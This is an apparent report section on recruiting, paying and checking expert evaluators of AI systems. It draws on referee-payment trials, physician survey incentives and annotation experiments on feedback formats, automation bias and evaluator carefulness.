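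With a retainer, the developer pays a fixed sum for the expert's availability. *Biology Open*, a scientific journal, tried both retainers and payment per manuscript in 2024. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) reports that some reviewers received £600 a quarter to review whatever the journal sent, up to three manuscripts, while others received £220 per manuscript. The retainer comes to £200 per manuscript if the journal sends three, but £600 if it sends only one. The journal saves money only if it sends all three, while the reviewer has a guaranteed income but can't turn down a long paper. In AI evaluation, a retainer would suit a developer that needs a toxicologist at short notice a few times a year, and it would have protected the writer whose project disappeared.

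### What cash did for journal referees

Academic journals ask researchers to read a submitted paper and advise the editor, normally without pay. Refereeing is the closest well-studied activity to expert evaluation of AI systems, because referees are busy professionals who judge someone else's work in writing, often for several hours. Unlike reviewing a company's chatbot, however, refereeing is a customary duty among colleagues.

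Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested paying peer reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*, a specialist medical journal (*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, 2025). From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated between two-week blocks in which every invitation offered $250 for a completed review and two-week blocks in which none did. Reviewers completed a review for 49.8% of invitations with the offer (206 of 414), compared with 42.2% of those without it (127 of 301). Reviews also arrived after 11 days instead of 12 when payment was offered.

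Part of the gain came from more people delivering the reviews they had agreed to do. Among those who accepted, about 94% of people with the offer delivered a review, compared with 88% of people without it. The acceptance rate was 52.7% with the offer and 47.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Editors rated 205 of the 333 reviews, and their scores showed no difference in quality. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, reports a median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups. However, more than a third of the reviews were not rated. The journal also alternated blocks of time instead of randomising individuals, so a fortnight with unusually dull papers could have affected the result. Three of the five authors held posts at the journal.

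The gain was expensive. Out of every 100 people who got the offer, 49.8 finished a review and collected $250, which comes to $12,450. But 42.2 would have finished one for nothing, so the money bought 7.6 extra reviews. In symbols, with a payment $w$ and completion rates $p_1$ with the offer and $p_0$ without it, each extra review cost

$$\frac{w\,p_1}{p_1 - p_0} = \frac{\$250 \times 0.498}{0.498 - 0.422} \approx \$1{,}640$$

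The cost per extra review is very uncertain. Cotton and colleagues' confidence interval runs from almost no effect to twice the effect they measured. If we hold the completion rate without payment at 42.2%, an extra review costs more than $40,000 at the low end of that interval and about $950 at the high end.

The journal could have got the same number of reviews without paying, by inviting more people. At the unpaid rate of 42.2%, 118 invitations produce as many reviews as 100 paid ones, and sending 18 more invitations costs far less than $12,450. Paying makes more sense when few people are suitable, or when the editor wants a particular person.

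AI developers mostly pay experts already, so their question is whether to pay more. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 invited lawyers would accept ten hours' work at $120 an hour, and 24 would accept at $150. Raising the rate would increase the total bill from $24,000 to $36,000, or $3,000 for each additional lawyer. Each would receive only $1,500 of that, because the other 20 would also be paid the higher rate.

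### Deadlines and public recognition

In a larger experiment comparing cash with cheaper methods, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014, *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*) randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first had six weeks to submit a report, the second had four weeks, and the third had four weeks and got $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks and a warning that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

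The shorter deadline, which cost nothing, cut the median turnaround time by about 12 days. Adding a $100 payment that rewarded only speed cut it by roughly another eight, and many of the referees offered the money sent their reports in the last week before the offer expired. Publishing turnaround times cut the median by two or three days. None of the four conditions made much difference to how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were.

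Tenured professors responded less than junior colleagues to the deadline and the $100 payment, and more to having their review times published. This may be because $100 matters less on a full professor's salary, while a reputation for delaying colleagues' papers is still embarrassing. If senior doctors and lawyers are similar, higher pay won't do much to correct an expert panel's skew towards people who are early in their careers or short of work. This is an inference from economists, and AI platforms pay larger sums.

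### Payment as part of a contract

*Biology Open* got much more striking results in a 2024 pilot, for which it recruited 80 reviewers in advance who committed to responding quickly. All 20 manuscripts got a decision within seven working days, and the journal's yearly editorial, *Biology Open 2024*, gives an average of 4.6. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports that the pilot included all the manuscripts that went to two of the journal's ten academic editors. Twenty manuscripts are too few to tell whether the retainer or the fee per manuscript worked better.

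The journal then made the scheme its standard route, with the £220 fee. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives this comparison for 2025.

| | Paid scheme | Conventional review |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 67% | 23% |
| Invitations with no reply | 13% | 39% |
| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 98% | 87% |
| Average time to first decision | 5.5 working days | 37.7 working days |

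Editors gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews, and the journal eventually accepted nearly the same share of papers under both systems.

Payment can't explain all of this, because it came with a promised turnaround. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that reviewers sign a contract beforehand and get nothing if the review is late or poor. The 67% who accepted had therefore already agreed to these terms before any manuscript arrived. The comparison group also consisted of different papers. A manuscript went to conventional review if no contracted reviewer knew the subject, or if it had come with reviews from a sister journal. Reviewers may have been harder to find for some of the slow papers.

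At *Critical Care Medicine*, a broadly similar payment raised acceptance by about five percentage points, while the gap at *Biology Open* was 44 points. Most of the *Biology Open* gap probably comes from the advance agreement and the deadline, although few reviewers might have signed such an agreement without a fee. Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, helped design the scheme but doesn't claim to have separated the effects of its parts. A developer may not need to separate them either if it can use them together, by signing up forty cardiologists in advance, telling them when work will arrive and paying them for delivering on time.

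### Paying physicians to answer surveys

Survey researchers have spent decades trying to get doctors to answer surveys, and they have often randomised the payment they offer. A survey takes minutes, while evaluating an AI system may take months, so these trials are mainly useful for understanding the first step, getting a busy doctor to respond. Most measure whether doctors reply but not how carefully they answer.

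In *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026) first emailed 280 US emergency physicians, offering each $200 for an 11-minute questionnaire, or nearly $1,100 an hour. The emails also stressed the survey's national importance and government funding. After six emails over about five months, 20 physicians had answered.

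The researchers then sent letters to 200 of the physicians who hadn't. All the letters repeated the $200 offer. Some, chosen at random, also contained a $2 bill, an empty debit card that the researchers would load with the $200 after the survey, or both. The letter alone brought replies from 8.8%, compared with 23.3% for the letter with the card, 35.6% with the $2 bill, and 29.1% with both. Each group had only about 50 physicians, so the differences between the last three could be due to chance, but all three clearly did better than the letter alone.

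For every 100 letters, the bills cost $200 and brought in about 27 more replies, or roughly $7.50 per extra reply on top of the $200 fee. That is much cheaper than $1,640 for an extra review, but filling in a questionnaire is a much smaller favour than writing a review.

Other trials also found that payment in advance works better than the same payment later. Wait, Geisen and colleagues (2018), in *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks*, randomly assigned US cancer specialists to receive either a $50 cheque with the survey or the promise of one. Among those sent the cheque, 41% took part, compared with 29% of those promised one. Kanaan, Wessely and Armstrong (2010), in *Differential effects of pre and post-payment on neurologists' response rates*, sent a survey to every practising consultant neurologist in the UK. Including a book token with the survey roughly doubled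 the odds of a reply, while promising one made no detectable difference.

The amount, form and timing of payment also matter. *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys* (2024) cites a study in which the response rate was 67.8% with a $50 cheque and 52.1% with a $20 cheque. In another study it cites, the rate was 34% with cash up front, 20% with an immediate cheque and 10% with a promised cheque. The paper adds that paying in advance becomes too expensive with a very long mailing list, since most of the money goes to people who never answer.

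Marcus and colleagues explain their result by reciprocity, the feeling that one should return a favour, even a $2 one. But the empty debit card was worth nothing until the physician had done the survey, so it wasn't a favour. It may have worked by making the $200 look real. This explanation could matter more for AI platforms. The writer in 科技迷M's feature closed the page the first time because an interview with an AI seemed suspicious, and a cautious doctor may do the same when promised $250 an hour. A developer could pay a modest sum on signing, or pay for the first two hours within a day. No trial has tested this on AI evaluators, but it would be cheap to try.

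### When payment puts people off

Some experts evaluate AI without pay because they think it is useful or interesting. Psychologists and economists have long worried that paying people to do something can reduce their own motivation to do it, an effect called *crowding out*. The claim may mean that people do less when they are offered pay, or that they do less once the payments stop.

In a 1971 experiment, Deci gave 24 students puzzles that most of them enjoyed. In the second of three sessions, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third session, when they were no longer paid, these students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first. The sample was tiny and the result statistically weak, but many later laboratory studies found something similar.

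In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave Israeli students 50 questions from an aptitude test. Students who weren't paid per answer got about 28 right on average. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, a few US cents, got 23, and those paid a full shekel got almost 35. Students did worse with a small payment than with none, probably because it turned a challenge into a badly paid job.

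Mellström and Johannesson found a similar effect in blood donation, a field where people care about the cause (*Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, 2008). They invited Swedish students to become donors. About half of the women agreed when offered no payment, but under a third agreed when offered roughly $7. The share recovered fully when the women could give the money to charity. Neither offer made a significant difference among men.

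The referee trials give little sign that pay weakens motivation, either while it is offered or after it ends. Referees have traditionally worked unpaid, out of duty and interest, so they ought to be vulnerable to this effect. At *Critical Care Medicine*, referees offered $250 were no less willing to review, and editors rated their reviews just as highly. After payments ended at the *Journal of Public Economics*, referees who had earned $100 for fast reviews were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline.

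But neither journal offered a very small fee, the kind Gneezy and Rustichini would expect to do harm. The follow-up in the economics experiment also measured how quickly people reviewed, not whether they still wanted to review years later. Survey trials do include small sums, and even $2 helped. However, those $2 bills were unconditional gifts, which a doctor can accept as a courtesy, whereas an offer of $2 for an hour of judging chatbots would be an insult.

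Most evaluators on platforms came for the money, so they have less goodwill to lose. The risk is greater for programmes that rely on volunteers. A hospital that asks its consultants to check a triage chatbot as a service to patients could well do worse by adding $15 an hour. Paying a professional fee or asking for unpaid help would be safer. This too is an inference, since no one seems to have tried both on the same group of doctors.

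### Authorship, credit and a good cause

INCLUDE-2.0 let its contributors choose between the payments described above and co-authorship of the paper. A contributor who chose co-authorship gave up $262.50 for 500 questions from one subject, or $1,650 for 2,000 questions from three subjects if all the questions needed parsing. The paper lists more than thirty names after the core team's, presumably including the contributors who chose co-authorship.

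Offering the choice between payment and authorship is sensible because people value authorship so differently. A doctoral student may need a publication to get her next job and would gladly give up a few hundred dollars for one. A family doctor with no academic ambitions would place little value on it. A programme that offers only authorship will therefore recruit mostly from universities, as the studies whose physicians signed as co-authors probably did. However, letting people choose does not show which group does better work, because the members of each group selected themselves.

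Authorship also has conditions that money doesn't. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expects an author to help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and take responsibility for it, so rating 60 chatbot answers is not enough by itself. A company that keeps its evaluations secret can't offer authorship because it has no paper to publish, and under Mercor's rule against naming clients, experts can't even list the client on a CV. A developer that can't give credit will probably have to pay more.

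Smaller forms of recognition have less evidence behind them. The closest test is the economics experiment, but it published how long referees took, so they may have sped up to avoid looking bad. *Biology Open* names its reviewers alongside its yearly editorial. A developer could do the same for experts who agree to it, or write each one a letter for their employer. Either would cost very little and, based on the economics experiment, might appeal most to the senior people who respond least to money.

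Early access to a new model is another reward that costs a developer little. It will mainly attract people who already like such tools, so it adds to the bias of a panel recruited from enthusiasts.

Survey evidence suggests that appeals to the public good do little to increase doctors' participation. *The effectiveness of recruitment strategies on general practitioner's survey response rates*, a systematic review, includes a trial that offered British family doctors either cash or a donation to charity. Offering £10 in cash roughly tripled the odds of a reply, and £5 doubled them. A £10 donation raised the odds by about 20% and a £5 donation by 12%, but both donation results are compatible with no effect. In the same review, lotteries helped a little and a free pen had an uncertain effect.

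A charity gains a few pounds from a survey, while catching a chatbot that misses heart attacks could do far more good. But evaluators don't always see their work as beneficial. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that many experts feel responsible for making the models accurate and thoughtful. In the same article, a video editor says she jokes with her friends that she is training AI to take her job, and that colleagues on the project feel much the same. An appeal to patients' safety will be more convincing if the developer can tell physicians which product they are testing and what it changed after their last report.

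## Designing the feedback task and interface

Once a busy expert has agreed to help, the developer has to decide what feedback to ask her for. A form with only two buttons can't record the specific things she notices about a model's answer, but she may not come back if the form has twenty questions.

### One contract clause, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a hospital's lawyer asks a model to draft a liability clause for a contract with a company that will store patient records. The model writes: "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees the Customer paid in the three months before the claim." A commercial lawyer would quickly see two problems. A leak of patient records could cost the hospital millions, far more than three months' fees. And if the leak happened before the hospital's first payment, the limit would be zero.

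| Format | What the lawyer returns | What the developer learns | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-down | Something is wrong | She approves a clause because it reads well |
| Pairwise comparison | She prefers a version that says twelve months | Which version is better, but not whether either is usable | She picks the longer or more polished version |
| Rubric | 2/2 for stating a limit, 0/5 for excluding data leaks, 0/3 for working before the first payment | Which of the listed criteria the clause fails | She ignores a fault that isn't on the list |
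| Critique | "The limit covers data leaks, our main risk, and could be zero at the start" | What is wrong and why | She mentions only what is easy to explain |
| Correction | A clause with a £5 million limit that doesn't apply to leaks of patient records | One answer she would accept | The developer treats her answer as the only right one |

Another lawyer might object to the correction because few suppliers accept unlimited liability. She would set a separate, higher limit for leaks instead.

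One can put a rough number on how much the simpler formats tell the developer. A bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. If an evaluator gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, her feedback carries on average

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. A thumb carries at most 1 bit, a score from 1 to 5 at most 2.3, and ten yes-or-no criteria at most 10. If lawyers approve 90% of clauses, each thumb carries only 0.47 bits, because the developer could have guessed most of them. The formula doesn't measure usefulness, however. An engineer may learn more from one sentence about data leaks than from ten ticks.

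### What takes the time

Published times come from very different tasks. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), crowd workers took about three seconds to sort a photograph into one of two categories. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked figures against tables, and each check took about 48 seconds after the first few. A first grading in GDPval took 109 minutes. Most of this difference probably comes from the amount of reading, not the format.

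Suppose the hospital's lawyer needs 12 minutes to read the clause properly, along with the rest of the contract. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down then adds a few seconds, a critique 4 minutes and a correction 15. In ten hours she could give about 50 thumbs ratings, 37 critiques or 22 corrections. A critique takes a third more time than a thumbs rating, including the reading, and gives the developer far more information. A thumbs rating is quick only when she has already read the clause for her own work or rates it without reading it.

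Simple formats don't guarantee agreement either, as the 71% agreement among GDPval's graders showed. In *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), six PhD students compared 33 pairs of AI-written reviews of research ideas. After the researchers dropped the pairs on which the ratings split evenly, only 18 were left. With scores, a developer also has to decide what counts as agreement. James notes that two people's scores can be perfectly correlated even if one always scores lower than the other. This difference does little harm when the developer wants to rank models, but a lot when any clause scored below 4 fails.

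### Extra work for bad news

If an expert has to write a correction only when she rejects an output, she has a reason to approve it. Survey researchers know that people learn to give whichever answer avoids follow-up questions.

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of requiring corrections with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures, shown next to the company tables they supposedly came from. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, although the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. Half the workers had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers. There was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers'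 characteristics.

Equal accuracy does little to reassure a developer looking for dangerous answers, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The developer could collect all the verdicts first and request corrections afterward as a separately paid task. It could also ask for a one-sentence explanation for every approval and rejection.

Another option is to pay extra for written feedback, as Moussa and colleagues did when evaluating ScholarEval, their system that searches the scientific literature and reviews research ideas. They recruited 18 scientists, from PhD students upwards, who each had at least one published paper. The scientists wrote up their own research ideas and got a review of each from either ScholarEval or OpenAI's Deep Research, without knowing which. They then scored the reviews, mostly on scales from 1 to 10. The whole process took about an hour per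 idea. Moussa and colleagues paid $25 for each idea, plus $10 if the scientist completed the written feedback, so the 46 evaluations cost between $1,150 and $1,610.

The scientists preferred ScholarEval on all six measures. For usefulness, they gave it an average of 7.8 and Deep Research 6.6. But the study doesn't show what effect the $10 bonus had, because every scientist was offered it. Some would surely have written comments without it. Scientists also earned the bonus for completing the comments, regardless of how useful they were. One who finished in 10 minutes earned $60 an hour, while one who spent 40 minutes earned $15 an hour. A developer that wants to know whether such a bonus works should offer it to a random half of its experts, then have the comments rated by someone who doesn't know which experts got the offer.

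### Rules or professional judgement

Task instructions can matter more than pay. Laux and colleagues borrowed a distinction from law and economics between rules, such as "don't drive faster than 55 miles per hour", and standards, such as "don't drive at excessive speed". They recruited 307 people on Prolific to decide whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user.

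One group got detailed rules, for example that an entrance must have no steps and a ramp must have a handrail. Another got incomplete rules that left out the handrail and the maximum height of a doorstep. The third got only the standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Everyone received £4.50. The researchers also offered a random subset of each group a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly selected answers were correct, which made six groups in all. The table gives the results by instruction and, separately, by bonus.

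| | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to rules |
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Bonus offered | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| No bonus offered | 78.2% | 2.47 |

People with both the full rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among people who had the full rules. People who spent more time were also more accurate only in that group, probably because looking harder at a ramp doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the handrail matters.

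Laux and colleagues conclude that rules raised accuracy more cheaply than a bonus did, and a rough calculation supports them. Someone who is right 80% of the time would earn the £3 bonus about two-thirds of the time, at an expected cost of £2. The bonus added about two correct answers per 100, so each extra correct answer cost roughly £1. The rules added almost eleven correct answers and 39 seconds of work. If the developer paid for those seconds at the same rate as the rest of the work, each extra correct answer would cost about 6p.

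This leaves out the cost of writing the rules, which Laux and colleagues didn't measure. Their rules were a few sentences based on German building codes. If a set of rules cost £1,000 to write, a project would need a little over 9,000 labels before the rules became cheaper than the bonus per extra correct answer, and few expert projects are that large.

The comparison also favours the rules because the researchers used the same rules to create the answer key. A person with only the standard might reasonably judge a gentle ramp without a handrail usable, and her answer would count as wrong. So part of the gain in accuracy just reflects people following their instructions. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest that domain experts may do better under standards, which let them use their expertise.

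For expert evaluators, a developer could use rules for what it must define itself, such as whether a clause with a spelling mistake can still pass. Standards are better for questions it hired a lawyer to answer, such as whether the clause protects a particular hospital. This is an inference, since Laux and colleagues studied crowd workers.

### Feedback inside working software

Many experts already read AI output as part of their jobs. If a lawyer drafts contracts in a program with a built-in model, the developer can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each clause and, with her permission and her client's, record how she edits it. Her edits are corrections that take her no extra time, but they are hard to interpret. She may have changed a clause because this client dislikes long sentences, or left a bad clause alone because she planned to delete the whole page.

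The bigger problem is that only some users press the button. Developers seldom publish how many doctors or lawyers give feedback on the AI tools they use at work, or how these people differ from colleagues who don't. If a share $q$ of outputs is bad, and users respond to a share $r_b$ of bad outputs and $r_g$ of good ones, the share of negative feedback is

$$\frac{q\,r_b}{q\,r_b + (1-q)\,r_g}$$

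Suppose 10% of 10,000 clauses are bad. If users respond to 5% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, the developer gets 50 thumbs-down and 90 thumbs-up, so 36% of the feedback is negative. A new version could raise or lower this figure just by changing who responds. The calculation also assumes that users recognise every bad clause, but the most dangerous ones may get a thumbs-up or no response because the lawyer didn't see the problem.

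A developer can reduce the first problem by asking for feedback on a small random sample of outputs and paying experts for their time. To address the second, it needs a separate tool where experts can review clauses without client deadlines. A separate tool also lets the developer hide which model wrote each clause, show the same clause to several experts and include rare cases. But it takes lawyers away from their work and requires them to learn the facts of someone else's contract. The developer can use in-product feedback to find possible problems and separate review to measure how common they are.

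### Fitting the task to a busy expert

**Session length.** A lawyer might spend ten minutes opening the tool and rereading the guidelines, which is a third of a 30-minute session but only a ninth of a 90-minute one. But Eckman and colleagues warn that labelling gets worse as people tire, and the experiments above are too short to show when that happens to professionals. Laux and colleagues' workers became faster and more accurate over 100 photographs, but that took them less than five minutes. A developer could start with sessions of about an hour, let experts save their work halfway through an item, and compare early verdicts with late ones.

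**Routing by specialty.** To build the dataset for testing ScholarEval, Moussa and colleagues tried to match six scientists to research ideas in their specialties, and told them to skip any idea outside them. Labels such as "biology" or "law" are too broad for this kind of matching. A lawyer who drafts technology contracts in England may not know which liability limits a Texas court would enforce. Narrow routing leaves fewer people for each item, so results take longer.

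**Evidence beside the output.** The hospital's lawyer can't see that the limit might be zero unless she knows when the first payment is due. The payment schedule should therefore be on the same screen as the output, along with the client's instructions. This could also reduce disagreement, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when context was missing or the wording was unclear.

Showing workers the evidence won't make up for knowledge they lack, though. Beck and colleagues put the source table and the definitions on every screen. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions. Only 21% accepted a figure that was correct but looked wrong. Domain experts should do better on these last two kinds of items, which are where a developer most needs them.

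**Abstaining.** An expert who has to answer every question will sometimes guess, and the developer can't tell the guess from a considered judgment. An abstain button helps, especially if the expert can choose a reason, such as "outside my field", "information missing" or "professionals would disagree", because each reason leads to a different next step. Experts who earn a fixed fee per item may abstain from the long ones, so the developer should pay for the time spent reading them.

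Developers can use an expert's stated confidence to decide when to pay for a second opinion. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $L$, a second expert costs $k$, and the second expert is always right. The developer should then pay for a second opinion whenever the first expert's confidence is below $1 - k/L$. With hypothetical costs of $500 for a wrong verdict and $100 for a second lawyer, the threshold is 80%. This only works if experts who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time, which the developer would have to check.

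### When AI fills in the grade first

A developer can save experts time by having a model grade the output first and asking the expert to confirm or change the grade. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suggested labels made annotation faster and cheaper. The danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it carefully enough.

Workers in the experiment judged the last seven figures correctly about two-thirds of the time. That is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure, since four of the seven were wrong. Whether the first three figures were correct or incorrect made no difference to how workers treated the rest. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth also made no difference, though it was worth an average of only 7.5p per worker.

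Attitudes to AI had a clearer association with performance. About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI and automation, but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about expert panels made up of AI enthusiasts.

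Every worker in this experiment saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one. A study of teachers comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, and its participants are more like the experts this report is about. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either an AI or another person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after teachers revised it was 22% larger under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

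Even experienced professionals sometimes defer to AI. It is unknown whether doctors and lawyers would do so when grading a chatbot, but they would have many wrong suggestions to catch. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems on more than 750 essays. The systems matched the human markers' degree class only about half the time. They often misjudged the best and worst essays, and developers usually care most about the extremes.

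Whether a human check improves the result depends on how good the suggestions already are. Let $e$ be the share of suggestions that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong suggestions that the expert accepts, and $f$ the share of correct ones that she wrongly changes. The final error rate is

$$e\,m + (1 - e)\,f$$

Suppose an expert reviewing an automatic grader's suggestions accepts 40% of the wrong ones and changes 5% of the correct ones to wrong ones. If half the suggestions are wrong, her review cuts the error rate from 50% to 22.5%. If 10% are wrong, the error rate falls only to 8.5%, and if 5% are wrong, it rises to almost 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer shouldn't assume that an expert's approval makes a good automatic grader better.

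Pre-filled grades can also make agreement misleading. Beck and colleagues warn that annotators who see the same suggestion may agree because they all accepted it, and that the resulting errors are particularly harmful in training because they tend to be more systematic than those people make alone.

### When AI points out problems

A model can write a critique for the expert to check instead of suggesting a grade. The expert still decides the grade, and the critique may draw her attention to something she missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

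The ScholarEval study suggests a similar benefit in science. On average, the scientists counted 2.7 references in ScholarEval's reviews that were new to them and that they would use, compared with 1.1 in Deep Research's. The reviews were about the scientists' own research ideas, so even well-matched experts found references they didn't know. The scientists were keen users of AI, which may have raised the scores for both systems.

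But AI critiques leave a lot out. Moussa and colleagues checked how well AI reviews covered 1,076 points that human reviewers had made about 117 research ideas. An automatic grader scored each point from 1 (not mentioned) to 5 (clearly expressed). The best version of ScholarEval averaged 2.8, with 3.7 for strengths and only 2.6 for weaknesses. An expert who checks only the problems the AI lists could therefore miss many that a colleague would raise.

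References need checking too. When chatbots wrote reviews without searching the web, at least 14% to 23% of the links they cited were broken. ScholarEval's links all worked, but a working link doesn't prove that the paper supports the claim.

### Blinding, random order and independent first judgements

*Blinding* means hiding information that could influence the evaluator, such as which company's model wrote an answer. The developer has to remove names and give all outputs the same layout, but the style can still reveal the source, as it could have to GDPval's graders. Moussa and colleagues tested their blinding by asking the scientists to guess which system they had seen, and the guesses did not correlate significantly with the truth. With only 46 evaluations, the test could have missed a weak ability to recognise the systems, but it takes seconds and any developer can copy it. Where experts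 review suggested grades, the study of Greek teachers is a reason not to label the grades as AI-generated.

The order of the outputs also affects how experts judge them. Eckman and colleagues describe how people may judge an item as more similar to the previous one than it is, or as more different. For example, a mediocre clause can look excellent after five terrible ones. Giving each expert a different random order stops the same clause from benefiting every time.

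In pairwise comparisons, the developer should randomise which output appears on the left. For example, lawyers might choose the new model's output 60% of the time on merit, but five percentage points more often when it is on the left and five points less often when it is on the right. Its measured win rate would be 65% if it were always on the left, but would average 60% if its position were randomised.

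Layout can change the results as well. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators labelled offensive language using five versions of a screen. The share of posts labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across the versions. A developer that redesigns its screen between two model releases could easily mistake a shift caused by the new layout for progress in the model. It should use the same screen for both models, or have experts regrade some of the old model's answers on the new screen.

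To limit automation bias, the developer can ask the lawyer to record her verdict and reasons before she sees the AI's grade or critique. She can then revise them, and the developer keeps both versions. If she spots the data leaks herself but learns from the AI that the limit could be zero, the two versions show the developer what each of them contributed. But if she does this for every clause, the AI saves her no time.

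A cheaper method is to hide the suggested grade on a random tenth of the clauses. If lawyers approve 70% of these but 85% of comparable clauses with the grade shown, the suggestions have probably swayed them. A second reading would be needed to show which verdicts were right. With 100 hidden grades, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points, so a small programme may need to hide more than a tenth.

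## Checking whether evaluators are careful and accurate

A lawyer who judged contracts well during screening may still not read the fortieth pair of clauses carefully. Developers commonly check for this by asking a second expert to judge some of the same items, showing the lawyer some items twice, or mixing in *golden questions*, which are items whose answers the developer already knows.

### A model of careful and careless judging

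*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator's care with a single number, $\eta$ (eta). In its model, an evaluator making pairwise comparisons judges each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. A lawyer with $\eta = 0.8$ guesses on a fifth of the pairs. The developer can't observe $\eta$ and has to estimate it from her answers.

The model doesn't assume that every pair has a right answer, because careful people can prefer different outputs. For a given pair, let $p$ be the probability that a careful evaluator picks the first output, and $p_e$ the probability that the auditor, a second expert who checks her work, picks it. Since a guess lands on the first output half the time, the evaluator picks it with probability

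$$q = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The two match if both pick the first output or both pick the second. If they judge independently, the probability of a match is

$$q\,p_e + (1-q)(1-p_e) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Now let $c = 4(p - \frac{1}{2})(p_e - \frac{1}{2})$ and call its average over all pairs $\bar{c}$. The expected match rate in an audit is then

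$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

The number $\bar{c}$ measures how clear and shared the preferences are. It is 1 if everyone agrees on every pair and 0 if every pair is a toss-up. If careful lawyers, including the auditor, would each pick the more popular clause about 77% of the time, $\bar{c}$ is 0.3. A perfectly careful lawyer then matches the auditor on only 65% of pairs, while someone who guesses every time matches on 50%.

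In a *self-consistency check*, the developer shows the same evaluator the same pair twice. Even when she is careful, her two answers differ with probability $\delta/2$, because a close call can go one way on Monday and the other on Thursday. When she guesses, they match half the time. The expected match rate is

$$\eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

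This formula doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so the check works even where lawyers disagree. It assumes that she is careful on both showings of a pair or on neither. If her attention varied independently between showings, $\eta^2$ would replace $\eta$, and the check would expose her lapses more quickly.

### How many items each check needs

Suppose a developer wants to tell a fully careful lawyer ($\eta = 1$) from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs ($\eta = 0.8$). It accepts a 5% chance of failing the first and a 5% chance of passing the second. If their expected match rates are $m_1$ and $m_0$, it needs about

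$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)} + \sqrt{m_0(1-m_0)}\right)}{m_1 - m_0}\right)^2$$

items. This formula uses the normal approximation, which treats the number of matches as following a bell curve. The 1.645 sets the 5% error rates, because 5% of the total area under such a curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and another 5% lies more than 1.645 below it. The table gives some illustrative results.

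| Check | Match rate, $\eta = 1$ | Match rate, $\eta = 0.8$ | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, $\bar{c} = 0.3$ | 65% | 62% | 2,800 |
| Audit, $\bar{c} = 0.55$ | 77.5% | 72% | 670 |
| Repeated items, $\delta = 0.1$ | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| Repeated items, $\delta = 0.5$ | 75% | 70% | 860 |

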